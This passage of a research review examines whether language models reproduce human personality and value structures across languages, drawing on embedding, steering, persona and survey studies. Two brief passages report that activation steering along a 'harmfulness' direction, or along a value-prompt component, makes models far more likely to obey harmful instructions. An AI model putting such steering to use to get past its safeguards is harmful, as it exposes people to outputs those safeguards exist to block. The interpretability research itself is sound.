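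In *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits*, Bouguettaya and Stuart (2025) sorted the embeddings of 2,818 English trait adjectives into six clusters. The most coherent cluster contained words such as "unlovable", "unattractive" and "incompetent", so the grouping seemed to follow word form and negativity more than personality. In a million Reddit comments, scales made from 50 Big Five adjectives distinguished the communities better than clusters derived from the embeddings did. For instance, conscientiousness words were most common in a forum about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

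This failure doesn't overturn Cutler and Condon's result, because the methods differ. Clustering puts each word in one group, whereas a factor can have "talkative" at one end and "quiet" at the other. Bouguettaya and Stuart also failed to recover extraversion when they clustered questionnaire items, although it was among the clearest components in the earlier study. Their results do show that a set of embeddings has no single built-in list of traits. The traits researchers find depend on how they group the words, as they do with human ratings.

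For values, Pellert and colleagues embedded the 57 PVQ-RR items. Raw embeddings rarely correlate negatively, because all the items are similar sentences about what is important to someone. They therefore subtracted the average of the 57 embeddings from each one, much like removing each language's average in the example above. Opposed values then correlated negatively, and an MDS map of the 19 values was roughly circular.

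The 171 correlations between values in the embeddings correlated .74 with the human ones, pooled across 49 cultural groups. After rotation, the embedding map's congruence with the pooled human map was .88 on one dimension and .82 on the other. Most of the 49 groups matched the pooled map more closely than the embeddings did, though the comparison slightly favours the groups because the pooled map includes their own data. The embeddings therefore have a recognizably human structure, but a researcher could not use them to tell Korean structure from American.

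Pellert and colleagues used only the English questionnaire and left multilingual testing for future work. Bouguettaya and Stuart also used only English. Since the PVQ-RR exists in many languages, researchers could embed each version and compare the results with answers from people who completed that version. But official translations are meant to express the same ideas as the original items, so similar maps might reflect good translation more than a shared value structure.

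### Answers that cluster by language

Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models*, embedded the answers models gave instead of questionnaire items. They wrote English questions about 87 values, translated the questions into other languages and collected answers from 15 models in 25 languages. They then translated the answers back into English so that an answer's language would not reveal its source. They trained an embedding model called UniVaR to place answers close together if they came from the same model in the same language.

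On a map of these embeddings, answers in the same language tended to cluster even when they came from different models. Chinese, Japanese and Korean were near one another, as were German, French and Spanish. English was some distance from the other European languages. In one example about vaccination, ChatGPT stressed freedom of choice in English and social responsibility in Chinese.

Some of this separation is expected, because UniVaR is trained to treat ChatGPT in English and ChatGPT in Chinese as different sources of values. But it is also trained to separate ChatGPT in English from other models in English, so training alone doesn't explain why different models cluster by language. Traces of the original language could survive translation and explain part of the clustering. Cahyawijaya and colleagues checked this with questions unrelated to values, such as programming tasks, and UniVaR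 was much worse at identifying the source of those answers.

The map is therefore evidence against the idea that models give one fixed set of English answers in every language. It doesn't show whether the answers match what people in each country believe, or how values correlate within a language. Aya and JAIS, two models trained on a lot of translated text, gave more similar answers across languages than the others did. This fits the idea that translated text carries some of the values of its source language.

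### Finding a direction for a value

Embeddings of words and answers show which texts a model represents as similar. Researchers can also look for the part of a model's internal activity that represents a value, and change it to see what happens. A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. To find a direction for tradition, say, researchers collect texts that express tradition and texts that do not, then subtract one average hidden state from the other:

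v = (average state with the value) − (average state without it)

They can then add a multiple of this direction to the hidden state while the model is answering:

h′ = h + αv

In this method, called steering, h is the original state and α sets how strongly it is pushed along the direction. If the model then agrees more with items about tradition, the direction affects its answers.

*Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 16 languages. It studied seven concepts that matter for AI safety, including fairness, truthfulness and harmfulness, in models from three families. The directions for each concept usually distinguished positive from negative examples in the languages the models had been exposed to. The similarity of these directions across languages depended on the training text. In Meta's 7-billion-parameter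 Llama 2, trained mostly on English, the English directions differed somewhat from those of the other languages, which resembled each other more. In BLOOMZ, trained on a more even mix, the main outliers were the languages with the least text: Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa.

Although English was a partial outlier, its directions still worked well in other languages. Without steering, the same Llama 2 model followed about 6% of harmful instructions in 11 other languages. Steering with the English harmfulness direction raised this to 94%, close to the 97% reached with each language's own direction.

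Xu and colleagues found that the directions for the seven concepts, as defined in English, are largely shared across languages, and that how strongly they are shared depends on how much text each language had. They used Google Translate to convert English examples into every other language and deliberately set cultural differences aside, so the results do not show that speakers of different languages share a concept of fairness. The models are also several generations old.

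### Whether the directions form Schwartz's circle

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, looked for a direction for each of Schwartz's ten values. They collected replies to about 26,000 real user questions and had another model judge whether each reply expressed a given value. They extracted each direction twice, once from ordinary replies and once from replies to prompts that told the model to prioritize the value, then isolated what the two versions shared.

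In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, two dimensions captured 72.5% of the variation among the ten shared directions, compared with about 22% if the variation had been spread evenly across all possible dimensions. The directions' positions on these two dimensions also matched Schwartz's circle fairly well. The fit for the four higher-order values was about .6 to .7, where 1 is perfect, and the fit for the ten individual values was better than chance.

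The researchers then used the English directions to steer answers to translated versions of the PVQ. The table gives the average increase in the steered value's score on the six-point scale.

| Language of the questionnaire | Directions from ordinary replies | Directions from value prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.86 | 2.44 |
| Spanish | 2.13 | 2.71 |
| French | 2.05 | 2.46 |
| Chinese | 1.37 | 1.49 |
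| Korean | 1.29 | 1.95 |

English directions clearly carry over to other languages, though less strongly to Chinese and Korean. Han and colleagues conclude that the directions capture meaning that doesn't depend on language, and the evidence supports this for each value taken separately. If pushing the model along the English direction for tradition makes it agree with Korean items about tradition, that direction is related to tradition in Korean too. But the circle came from English text. To find out whether tradition has the same neighbours in Korean, the researchers would have to extract all ten directions from Korean text and map them.

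In the same study, the part of each direction that came only from the value prompts was similar for all ten values and did not form a circle. Adding it to the hidden state made models far more likely to obey harmful instructions. Telling a model to value tradition therefore seems to activate both a representation of tradition and a general tendency to follow instructions. Persona prompts may do something similar, which would be one reason to study a model's answers in Korean separately from its answers when it is told to be Korean.

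A larger comparison found weaker evidence for the circle. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 20 values with seven steering methods and compared the similarities between the directions with those between evenly spaced points on a circle. The highest rank correlation was .51, in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, before assistant training. The same method reached only .33 in the assistant version. Assistant training may blur distinctions between values, much as it seems to push several personality traits toward the same desirable profile.

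Abootorabi and colleagues treat the evenly spaced circle as universal, so even a high score in this comparison would not show which culture's value structure a model represents. A model that accurately represented the flatter Turkish structure could score lower than one that represented Schwartz's theory.

### What a model assumes when no country is named

Shared directions don't show which culture a model relies on by default. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Culture Within*, using 9,261 everyday situations based on descriptions of social norms in 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a present, and the model is asked what the host should do with it. According to the description for Indonesia, people there generally don't open gifts immediately. The researchers varied the rest of the prompt and had two other models judge whether the advice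 matched the norm.

| Information added to the situation | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 40% | 52% |
| Country | 58% | 63% | 75% |
| Country and its actual norm | 93% | 93% | 96% |
| Country and a false norm | 18% | 16% | 43% |

When the prompt named no country, the advice matched the norms of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of other countries. Naming the country reduced this gap to 7–9 points.

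The hidden states showed a similar default. Arif and colleagues measured how far naming each country moved the hidden state at the point where the model begins its answer. In all three models, naming the United States moved it least. The further naming a country moved the state, the more it improved the advice, with correlations of .49 to .65 across countries. Most of this relationship remained without the five English-speaking countries. So the models behave as though they were in the United States unless the prompt names another country.

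The models also represent differences between countries. Their hidden states tended to be similar for countries with similar answers in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. The correlations were only .28 to .52. They concern distances between countries, so they don't show how values correlate among people within a country, such as Indonesia or the United States.

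A false norm in the prompt can override a local norm that the model has learned. Llama gave the right advice for many situations when told only the country, but it kept to that advice in only 26% of them when the prompt also contained a false norm. The figure rose to 89% when the researchers blocked the model's access to the false norm while it was answering. Models almost always followed a false norm attributed to a guide to local customs, but did so much less often when the user expressed doubt about it.

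This is the clearest internal evidence of an English-centred default, but every prompt was in English. A prompt written in Indonesian might move the hidden state in the same direction as naming Indonesia does, or it might leave the American default in place. Comparing the shift from writing in Indonesian with the shift from naming Indonesia in English would separate the effect of language from the effect of a stated country.

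### Shared directions, different answers

A value direction shows how a model's state changes when a value becomes more prominent. A model can share a direction across languages and still answer differently in each, because its answer also depends on its starting state. Suppose a model chooses to report a friend's crime whenever its state is above 0 along a "rule of law" direction. If the dilemma puts the state at 1 in English and −1 in Chinese, the model reports the friend only in English. Adding 2 along the direction moves the states to 3 and 1, so the model reports the friend in both languages.

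In *Same Values, Different Languages*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 12 Chinese social values, such as harmony, patriotism and rule of law. They drew topics from the newspaper *People's Daily* and had a model write dilemmas in Chinese, each with one action that upheld a value and one that sacrificed it. They then translated the dilemmas into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish. Models often answered the same dilemma differently depending on the language. Mistral-7B's average support for the 12 values was 64 in Chinese, 88 in English and 91 in Russian, while Qwen3-8B's stayed between 89 and 94 in the four languages with published averages. Yet directions extracted from Chinese text increased support for the values in all five other languages.

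The directions are less specifically Chinese than the values' name suggests. In each dilemma, the alternative to the Chinese value was an action that put short-term or personal gain first. A direction for decent behaviour in general could therefore produce much of the effect without a distinct representation of Chinese values. Mistral's low score in Chinese shows that prompting in a culture's own language doesn't guarantee more support for values associated with that culture.

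Similar answers can also come from different internal arrangements, because many different changes to a model's thousands of internal numbers would lead to the same choice between two options. Three of the methods that Abootorabi and colleagues tested learn a direction by adjusting it until the model produces the desired answers. These methods steered the model about as well as methods that average over contrasting texts, but the similarities between the directions they learned had almost no relation to Schwartz's circle, with correlations of .03 to .12 in the model before assistant training.

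The difference appeared in values the researchers had not targeted. When directions followed the circle more closely, steering toward one value also tended to raise compatible values and lower opposing ones. Two models, or one model in two languages, could therefore give the same answers about obedience but differ in whether steering toward obedience also raises tradition or lowers independence.

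## GPT-4 answering as Americans and as Koreans

Niszczota and colleagues ran their experiment with American and Korean personas in August 2023 and published it in 2025. The prompt described the person only as an adult from one of the two countries. The model rated ten pairs of descriptions, such as "anxious, easily upset", from 1 to 7. Each Big Five trait score is the sum of two of these ratings, so it ranges from 2 to 14.

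The researchers had each persona answer in English and Korean. They ran each of the eight combinations of persona, language and model (GPT-4 or GPT-3.5) 1,000 times, at the highest temperature to get the most varied answers. The main results concern GPT-4 because 35% of GPT-3.5's Korean output was in the wrong format and, in both languages, its two answers about the same trait were essentially unrelated.

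### Five correct differences

The human benchmark came from Americans who answered the English version and Koreans who answered the Korean one. The Koreans scored lower than the Americans on all five traits. GPT-4's Korean personas also scored lower than its American personas on all five when the Korean personas answered in Korean and the American personas in English. The table gives each gap in points and as Cohen's d, which divides the gap by the typical spread within the groups.

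| Trait | People: points | People: d | GPT-4: points | GPT-4: d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Agreeableness | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.38 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Emotional stability | 1.30 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Openness | 2.30 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.59 |

GPT-4 understated the gaps in points between Americans and Koreans on agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness, and its openness gap was less than a third of the human one. It also understated the openness gap in d, which divides the gap by the standard deviation, but it exaggerated the other two. The results differ because GPT-4's answers varied so little that dividing by their standard deviation produced a large d. Its dispersion retention (the standard deviation of its answers divided by that of people's answers) was between .28 and .58.

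GPT-4 also scored both groups too high across the five traits, by an average of 1.11 points for Americans and 1.70 for Koreans. Real Americans scored higher than real Koreans on every trait, so the inflated scores put GPT-4's Koreans closer to real Americans (0.49 points away on average) than to real Koreans (1.70 points away). An English-centred model would produce this pattern, but so would a model that describes everyone favourably.

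The human gaps are uncertain too. In results that Niszczota and colleagues looked up from a 120-item Big Five questionnaire, the openness gap between Americans and Koreans was only 0.08 in standardized units, and there was almost no gap in neuroticism. GPT-4's openness gap of 0.59 is far larger than this human estimate but smaller than the other one.

### Separating language from persona

The comparison above changes both the persona and the language. Having the American persona answer in Korean and the Korean persona answer in English separates the two effects. For conscientiousness, the American persona scored 12.57 in English and 11.71 in Korean, and the Korean persona scored 12.43 in English and 11.57 in Korean. Switching from English to Korean lowered the score by 0.86, and switching from the American to the Korean persona lowered it by 0.14, so language accounts for most of the gap.

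The same calculation for all five traits gives these results, in points. A positive number means the American persona, or the English questionnaire, produced the higher score.

| Trait | Total gap | Part from persona | Part from language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.44 | 1.10 | −0.66 |
| Agreeableness | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Emotional stability | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
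| Openness | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

GPT-4's extraversion gap of 0.44 almost exactly matches the human gap, but only because two larger effects partly cancel out. The Korean persona lowered extraversion by more than twice the human gap, while using the Korean language raised it.

The persona's effect on agreeableness depended on the language. In English, the American persona scored 0.29 higher than the Korean one, as in the human data. In Korean, the Korean persona scored 0.12 higher, so a researcher who tested only in Korean would have concluded that GPT-4 reversed the human difference.

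The part from language also includes any differences between the two versions of the questionnaire. For example, one English item is "critical, quarrelsome", while its Korean counterpart pairs "critical" with a phrase meaning roughly "fond of debate". Enjoying debate is easier to admit to than being quarrelsome, and agreeing with this item lowers the agreeableness score, so the wording could help explain why both personas were less agreeable in Korean. The real Koreans also answered the Korean version, so its wording may have contributed to the human gap too.

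### Why the averages say little about structure

Getting all five differences right is weak evidence that GPT-4 captures how Americans and Koreans differ on particular traits, because all five go in the same direction. A model that rated Koreans slightly lower on every desirable trait would also get them right.

Averages also don't constrain correlations, as the invented groups A and B showed at the start. The experiment's only evidence about structure is whether the two items for each trait agree. Niszczota and colleagues measured this with Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when the items rise and fall together and close to 0 when they are unrelated. For emotional stability, alpha was .73 in the original American study but .19 for GPT-4 in English and .16 in Korean. If both items vary equally, these figures imply a correlation between being anxious and not being calm of about .57 in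 people and .10 or less in GPT-4's answers. Alpha for agreeableness fell from .40 in people to .07 for GPT-4 in English and .04 in Korean. Only extraversion stayed near the human value of .68, with an alpha of .54 in English and .70 in Korean. The original Korean study has no alphas for comparison.

GPT-4 could produce these low figures even if it connects calmness with a lack of anxiety. Every run in a condition had the same one-sentence persona, so the answers varied mostly by chance, as in other repeated runs of one model.

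Even with better personas, this questionnaire could not show whether a language model has five personality factors or six. It has no items on greed or modesty, so the sixth factor, honesty-humility, could not appear. The five- and six-factor models also differ in whether they group anger with anxiety or with intolerance, but the item "anxious, easily upset" combines anxiety and something close to anger in one rating.

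Two items are also too few to define a factor on their own. They have only one correlation, which should equal the product of their two loadings, so a correlation of .36 could come from loadings of .6 and .6, or of .4 and .9. With a third item, the loadings could be calculated, because there would be three correlations for three unknown loadings.

Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025), in *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*, ran an experiment that could distinguish a five-factor personality structure from a six-factor one. They used simulated characters to repeat the 2004 English study that had found the six HEXACO factors in the self-ratings of 310 people. GPT-4 wrote 310 biographies, with occupations distributed roughly as in the census for England and Wales, and then rated each character on about 1,700 adjectives.

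Neither the five-factor nor the six-factor solution matched the human one. With five factors, only introversion and dishonesty consisted of words that went together consistently. With six, disagreeableness did too, but nothing corresponded to conscientiousness or emotionality, which appeared only when Mercer and colleagues extracted seven factors. So dishonesty, which resembles the factor that distinguishes HEXACO from the Big Five, appeared before conscientiousness, which both models include. The study was entirely in English, and a Korean version would need Korean trait words. It could test whether agreeableness splits in two, as it does among Korean speakers when researchers extract five factors.

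Matching the whole distribution of human scores, rather than just the averages, doesn't solve the problem either. *Can LLMs Express Personality Across Cultures?* (Dey, Khanter and colleagues, 2025) compared the distribution of each Big Five trait in three models with human data from six countries. The researchers told each model which country it came from and described two of that country's customs. Answers to questions about everyday local situations matched the human distributions more closely than answers to standard questionnaires did. But the researchers simulated people by drawing each answer separately at random, using the model's probabilities for that question's options. As a result, the simulated people had no consistent personality, and the method could not reproduce correlations between traits.

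### A six-factor questionnaire in four languages

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, used a much longer questionnaire, the HEXACO-100, to study a different question, gender bias. They prompted six models in English, Korean, Japanese and Chinese to act as hiring managers who had just hired "Candidate A". The prompt gave only the candidate's sex, and the model rated the candidate on all 100 items. The researchers did this 400 times for each combination of model, language and sex.

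The six models are GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from American companies, DeepSeek from China, HyperCLOVA X from Korea, and Syn-Pro, which a Korean and a Japanese company developed for Japan. The human baseline comes from Lee and Ashton's 2020 study of sex differences in 347,192 people from 48 countries. The study doesn't cover mainland China, so Choi and colleagues used the Hong Kong data instead.

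The largest differences were in emotionality, which women rate higher in themselves than men do. The table shows how much higher, as Cohen's d.

| | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Claude | 1.49 | 2.04 | 1.72 | 1.52 |
| GPT | 1.76 | 0.93 | 1.47 | 1.35 |
| Gemini | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
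| Syn-Pro | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| HyperCLOVA X | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

The American models neither follow local differences reliably nor repeat their English answers in other languages. If they applied one American stereotype everywhere, their gaps would be about the same size in every language. Gemini comes closest to this, but even its gap is smallest in Korean, as the human gap is. GPT's gap in Korean is about half the size of its gap in English. Claude's gaps are in the opposite order to the human ones, with the largest in Korean and the smallest in English.

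Claude's Korean figure is five times the human one, but this probably overstates the difference, for the same reason as GPT-4's results do. Claude rated women 0.41 points higher than men on a five-point scale, and its ratings of each sex had a standard deviation of 0.20. If people's scores had a standard deviation of, say, 0.6, the same 0.41 points would give a d of about 0.7, which is less than twice the human figure. The difference between the American and East Asian models is better supported because it also appears in points, with average gaps of 0.33 for the American models and 0.08 for the East Asian ones.

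The human figures also come from people describing themselves, while the model figures come from descriptions of a hypothetical stranger. Choi and colleagues therefore present this as a comparison of size, not as two measurements of the same thing.

The audit can't show whether a model has six factors. The researchers scored each factor by averaging the 16 items that the questionnaire assigns to it, without checking whether those items correlate. A factor analysis of these answers would reveal little, since the simulated candidates differed only in sex. Any items that a model links to being a woman would correlate for that reason alone.

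The audit also provides some evidence about facets, the narrower traits that make up each factor. Emotionality has four, and the sex difference in people is larger for some than for others. A model that had learned the Korean pattern should reproduce these relative sizes.

| Facet | Koreans | Americans | Gemini, Korean | Gemini, English | HyperCLOVA X, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fearfulness | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.85 | −0.11 |
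| Anxiety | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Dependence | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Sentimentality | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

When Gemini answers in Korean, its figures are all within 0.15 of those for real Koreans and much further from those for Americans. Its English answers also put the facets in the same order as among Koreans, so the order seems to be a general feature of Gemini rather than a sign of local knowledge. HyperCLOVA X, the Korean model, matches Koreans less closely. It differs from them most in sentimentality, and it rates men as slightly more fearful than women.

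A factor score can also match the human one by accident. Syn-Pro's emotionality gap in Japanese was 0.54, close to the 0.47 found among Japanese people. But Syn-Pro overstated the differences in sentimentality and dependence and understated those in fearfulness and anxiety, and these errors cancelled out.

Choi and colleagues also ranked the 16 emotionality items by how strongly each model linked them to women, then compared the rankings between languages. The average correlation was .44. Claude's rankings correlated at .83 between English and Japanese but only .26 between English and Korean. Some of the low correlations probably reflect chance, especially for HyperCLOVA X, whose differences were close to zero. Claude's differences in Korean were large on every item, so its ranking does seem to change with the language. Without item-level human data, we can't tell whether it changes toward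 the Korean pattern.

### Language switching without a national persona

Bilingual people also answer personality questionnaires differently in each language. *Exploring the Impact of Language Switching on Personality Traits in LLMs* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which Spanish–English bilinguals scored higher on extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness in English. A model whose scores change with the language is therefore not necessarily making a mistake.

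Amidei and colleagues gave GPT-4o a short Eysenck questionnaire 100 times in each of six languages. The questionnaire has 24 yes-or-no questions and four scales, including extraversion and neuroticism, each scored from 0 to 6. Extraversion ranged from 3.05 in English to 4.45 in Slovak, and neuroticism from 1.19 in Turkish to 3.11 in English.

To test whether the translations caused these differences, the researchers compared each language's published version with one from Google Translate. They conclude that the differences in extraversion and neuroticism may come more from the language than from the translation. The Slovak and Brazilian Portuguese results fit that conclusion, since the two versions gave similar scores on both scales. But in Spanish, neuroticism fell from 2.79 with the published version to 1.15 with the machine translation, and in Hebrew it fell from 2.70 to 1.29. Rewording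 the questions within one language can therefore change the scores almost as much as switching languages.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, tried to rule out another cause, the tendency to choose whatever sounds good. They grouped statements from a 120-item Big Five questionnaire into sets of three that were about equally desirable, and had four models rank the statements in each set in six languages. Some differences between languages remained. In the three newer models, neuroticism was lower in Chinese than in other languages and extraversion was lower in Spanish. But ranking has a drawback for studying structure because, like centring, it creates correlations by arithmetic alone.

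An older experiment shows how unreliable such comparisons can be. Romero, Fitz and Nakatsuma (2024), in *Do GPT Language Models Suffer From Split Personality Disorder?*, gave GPT-3 the ten-item inventory in ten languages. The model gave no usable answers in Russian and often slipped into English in several other languages. The nine languages besides Russian produced 695 completed questionnaires, only 29 of them in Korean. The correlation between extraversion and agreeableness was .71 in Chinese and −.33 in Korean. With 29 cases, the Korean correlation is compatible with no relationship, so these figures can't establish a separate structure for each language. Romero and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had no consistent personality even within a single language.

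The language of a questionnaire still affects newer models' answers. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models a 50-item Big Five questionnaire and six other questionnaires in English and Chinese. GPT-5.4's profile changed least. Across the models, Chinese tended to raise extraversion and lower agreeableness, emotional stability and openness. Korean had the same four effects on GPT-4. The rise in extraversion, at least, doesn't seem to reflect knowledge of Koreans, who score lower on it than Americans do.

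The effect may be smaller outside questionnaires. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) scored Big Five traits from dialogues and found generally small differences between English and Japanese, with larger ones only for certain combinations of personality, role and style.

### Knowledge, stereotypes, wording and training

Niszczota and colleagues think GPT-4 most likely learned real differences between Americans and Koreans from text people wrote. They consider the main alternative, that it repeated national stereotypes, less likely because such stereotypes are usually wrong. In one review they cite, only 17% of 141 correlations between national stereotypes and traits measured in convenience samples were above .30. The share was 43% for representative samples, but this was based on only seven correlations.

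This argument shows that stereotypes are a poor guide in general, but they could still be right about one pair of countries. The crossed design gives some support to the stereotype explanation. The Korean persona by itself had its largest effect on extraversion, where the human gap is smallest, and almost none on conscientiousness, where the human gap is second largest. A common stereotype of Koreans as reserved but hard-working would produce that result.

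Canada and the United States make a better test, because beliefs about Canadians and Americans differ more than the people themselves seem to. According to *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship*, Canadians' image of themselves is almost the opposite of Americans'. But when people in both countries rated someone they knew well, the average personality profiles were the same.

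Amidei and colleagues had GPT-4o answer a personality questionnaire in English as a native speaker from each of five countries. It scored 2.04 on neuroticism as a Canadian and 3.47 as an American. When asked to explain its answers, it often mentioned community and harmony for Canada, which the researchers see as reliance on stereotypes. But a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached an answer. An older survey with Eysenck's questionnaire also found lower neuroticism in Canada, so we can't tell from GPT-4o's answers whether it reproduced a stereotype or a difference measured in people.

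Stereotypes and knowledge may also be hard to separate in the training text. *National character stereotypes mirror language use*, a study of Canadian and American tweets, links national stereotypes to how people in each country write. A model could then pick up the stereotype of Canadians from their own words, without reading any claim about what Canadians are like.

Beliefs about men and women are usually more accurate than beliefs about nations, so Niszczota and colleagues suggest testing models on sex differences across cultures. The HEXACO audit comes close to that test. The models nearly always got the direction of the sex difference in emotionality right, but its size often had little to do with the country. This suggests that they have learned a widely shared belief about the sexes more than how the difference varies between countries.

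The remaining explanation is the training that follows the initial learning from text. This training could account for GPT-4's inflated scores, because human raters reward pleasant answers, but it is less likely to have created the gap between Americans and Koreans. Niszczota and colleagues argue that raters trying to prevent unflattering portraits of other cultures would have raised the Koreans' scores and narrowed the gap. The inflation was in fact greater for Koreans.

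This training may also explain part of the language effect. Choi and colleagues point out that companies do most of it in English, so its effects may carry over only partly to other languages. In Shao and colleagues' study, all nine models failed to give a valid answer on more items in English than in Chinese (17% against 9% overall), which is consistent with their having learned mainly in English to avoid describing themselves as people. If so, a model's scores could change in Korean partly because its assistant training has less influence there, rather than because it has learned how Koreans answer. Comparing the same model before and after assistant training, in both languages, would test this directly.

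## World Values Survey answers across languages and countries

In the World Values Survey, people in dozens of countries answer questions about religion, politics, work, family and trust in institutions. The questions cover so many subjects that researchers often compare the correlations between answers without first looking for factors.

In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) put 143 World Values Survey questions to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Meta's LLaMA 3, Mistral, EuroLLM (designed for European languages) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models answered in English, German and Czech, without a persona. The abstract mentions five countries, but the tables compare the models with people in six: the United States, the United Kingdom, Czechia, Germany, Iran and China.

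Each model answered all the questions in a single conversation, and Libovický treated each conversation as one respondent. In half the setups the model gave only a number, and in the other half it wrote out its reasons first. Libovický made some questions less personal, for example by asking about "human life" instead of "your life", so that the models would not refuse to answer.

### Self-correlation distance

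Most comparisons between models and surveys take one question at a time. Self-correlation distance compares the relationships between questions instead, in four steps:

1. Correlate every pair of questions across the people in one country. With 143 questions, this gives 10,153 correlations.
2. Do the same for the model, using conversations in place of people.
3. Subtract each human correlation from the model's correlation for the same two questions.
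4. Square the differences, add them up and take the square root.

As a formula, with m for the model's correlations and h for the human ones, this is

D = √(Σᵢⱼ (mᵢⱼ − hᵢⱼ)²)

Suppose there are only three questions, and their correlations are .4, .1 and 0 in people's answers but .7, .4 and .2 in the model's. The squared differences are .09, .09 and .04, which add up to .22. A correlation table contains each pair twice, so the sum is .44, and the distance is its square root, about .66.

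Without the subtraction, the norm of a single table measures how strongly a group's answers are correlated overall. For a table of 143 questions, it should be at least √143, or about 12, because each question correlates perfectly with itself. Libovický reports norms between 1.06 and 1.66 for the six countries, so these figures must be on a reduced scale and are useful only for comparison with one another.

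The table shows how far the models' English answers were from those of Americans. The error on averages is the mean squared difference between average answers, after rescaling every question to run from 0 to 1.

| Compared with Americans | Error on averages | Self-correlation distance |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3, number only | .073 | 1.26 |
| LLaMA 3, reasons first | .059 | 1.29 |
| Mistral, number only | .041 | 1.17 |
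| Mistral, reasons first | .022 | 1.62 |
| EuroLLM, number only | .059 | 1.56 |
| EuroLLM, reasons first | .125 | 1.74 |
| Qwen 2.5, number only | .074 | 2.13 |
| Qwen 2.5, reasons first | .062 | 1.25 |
| British people | .009 | 0.79 |
| Germans | .016 | 0.78 |
| Chinese people | .043 | 0.92 |
| Iranians | .046 | 0.95 |

When Mistral gave its reasons first, its average answers were closer to those of Americans than Chinese or Iranian respondents' answers are. But its correlations were further from the American ones than any other country's are. The six countries' correlations differ from one another by 0.64 to 0.95, while the models' differed from the American ones by 1.17 to 2.13 across the three languages.

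Mistral's correlations were too strong, with a norm of 2.80 compared with 1.66 for Americans. Views on one political question predicted views on another much better in Mistral's conversations than they do in people, where the link is weak. Across all setups, those with smaller errors on averages tended to have larger self-correlation distances (a correlation of −.39). This pattern also held for LLaMA and Mistral separately, but not for EuroLLM or Qwen.

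In the detailed results, German prompts produced the correlations closest to those of Germans in only one of the eight combinations of model and prompt type. In the other seven, English or Czech prompts came closer. If switching language brought out a local structure, the German prompts should have come closest.

The results don't show an American structure either. In English, the closest country was China in five of the eight combinations and the United Kingdom in the other three. This doesn't mean the models had a Chinese structure, because the distance depends on the strength of correlations as well as their pattern, and Chinese answers are more weakly correlated overall than American ones. Real Germans are also closer to Chinese people (0.64) than to British people (0.72) on this measure. These four models fit the "neither" outcome best, even though Mistral's average answers were closest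 to those of Americans.

The detailed results contain a few exceptions to Libovický's claim that the models' answers are always further from people's answers than different countries' answers are from each other. For example, when LLaMA gave its reasons before answering in German, its answers were at a distance of 0.89 from Chinese people's, slightly closer than Americans' answers were.

### Whether too few runs explain the distance

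The large distances could come from unreliable estimates of the models' correlations. If two questions are unrelated, their correlation in a sample of n respondents will typically be about 1/√n away from zero. That is .02 for the 2,596 Americans in the survey, but .10 for 100 conversations and .20 for 25. Because the distance squares every difference, these errors add up instead of cancelling out. Even a model with the same underlying correlations as the Americans would therefore appear to differ from them, and the fewer times it had answered, the larger the distance would tend to be.

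Libovický recommends at least 100 runs for a stable comparison of averages but does not report how many runs the correlations came from. The paper also omits a simple control, which would be to pick an equally small number of Americans at random and measure their distance from the full American sample.

If every setup used the same number of runs, chance errors should have raised all the norms by similar amounts. But LLaMA's norm was only 0.67 when it answered in German with a number alone, lower than any country's norm. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain norms of 2.80 for Mistral and 3.33 for Qwen. This argument would be weaker if LLaMA gave the same answer to some questions every time, because those questions would add no correlations to its norm.

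The published norms and distances are also slightly inconsistent. Mistral's norm of 2.80 and China's of 1.13 imply a distance of at least 1.67, but the table gives 1.58. Perhaps the two calculations used different sets of questions. Small differences between the distances are therefore weak evidence, though noise probably isn't the main reason for the largest differences.

Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, included the missing control, though only for the United States. They gave a model the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of each real respondent from three American surveys. They then measured how strongly answers to questions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, correlated across the simulated people.

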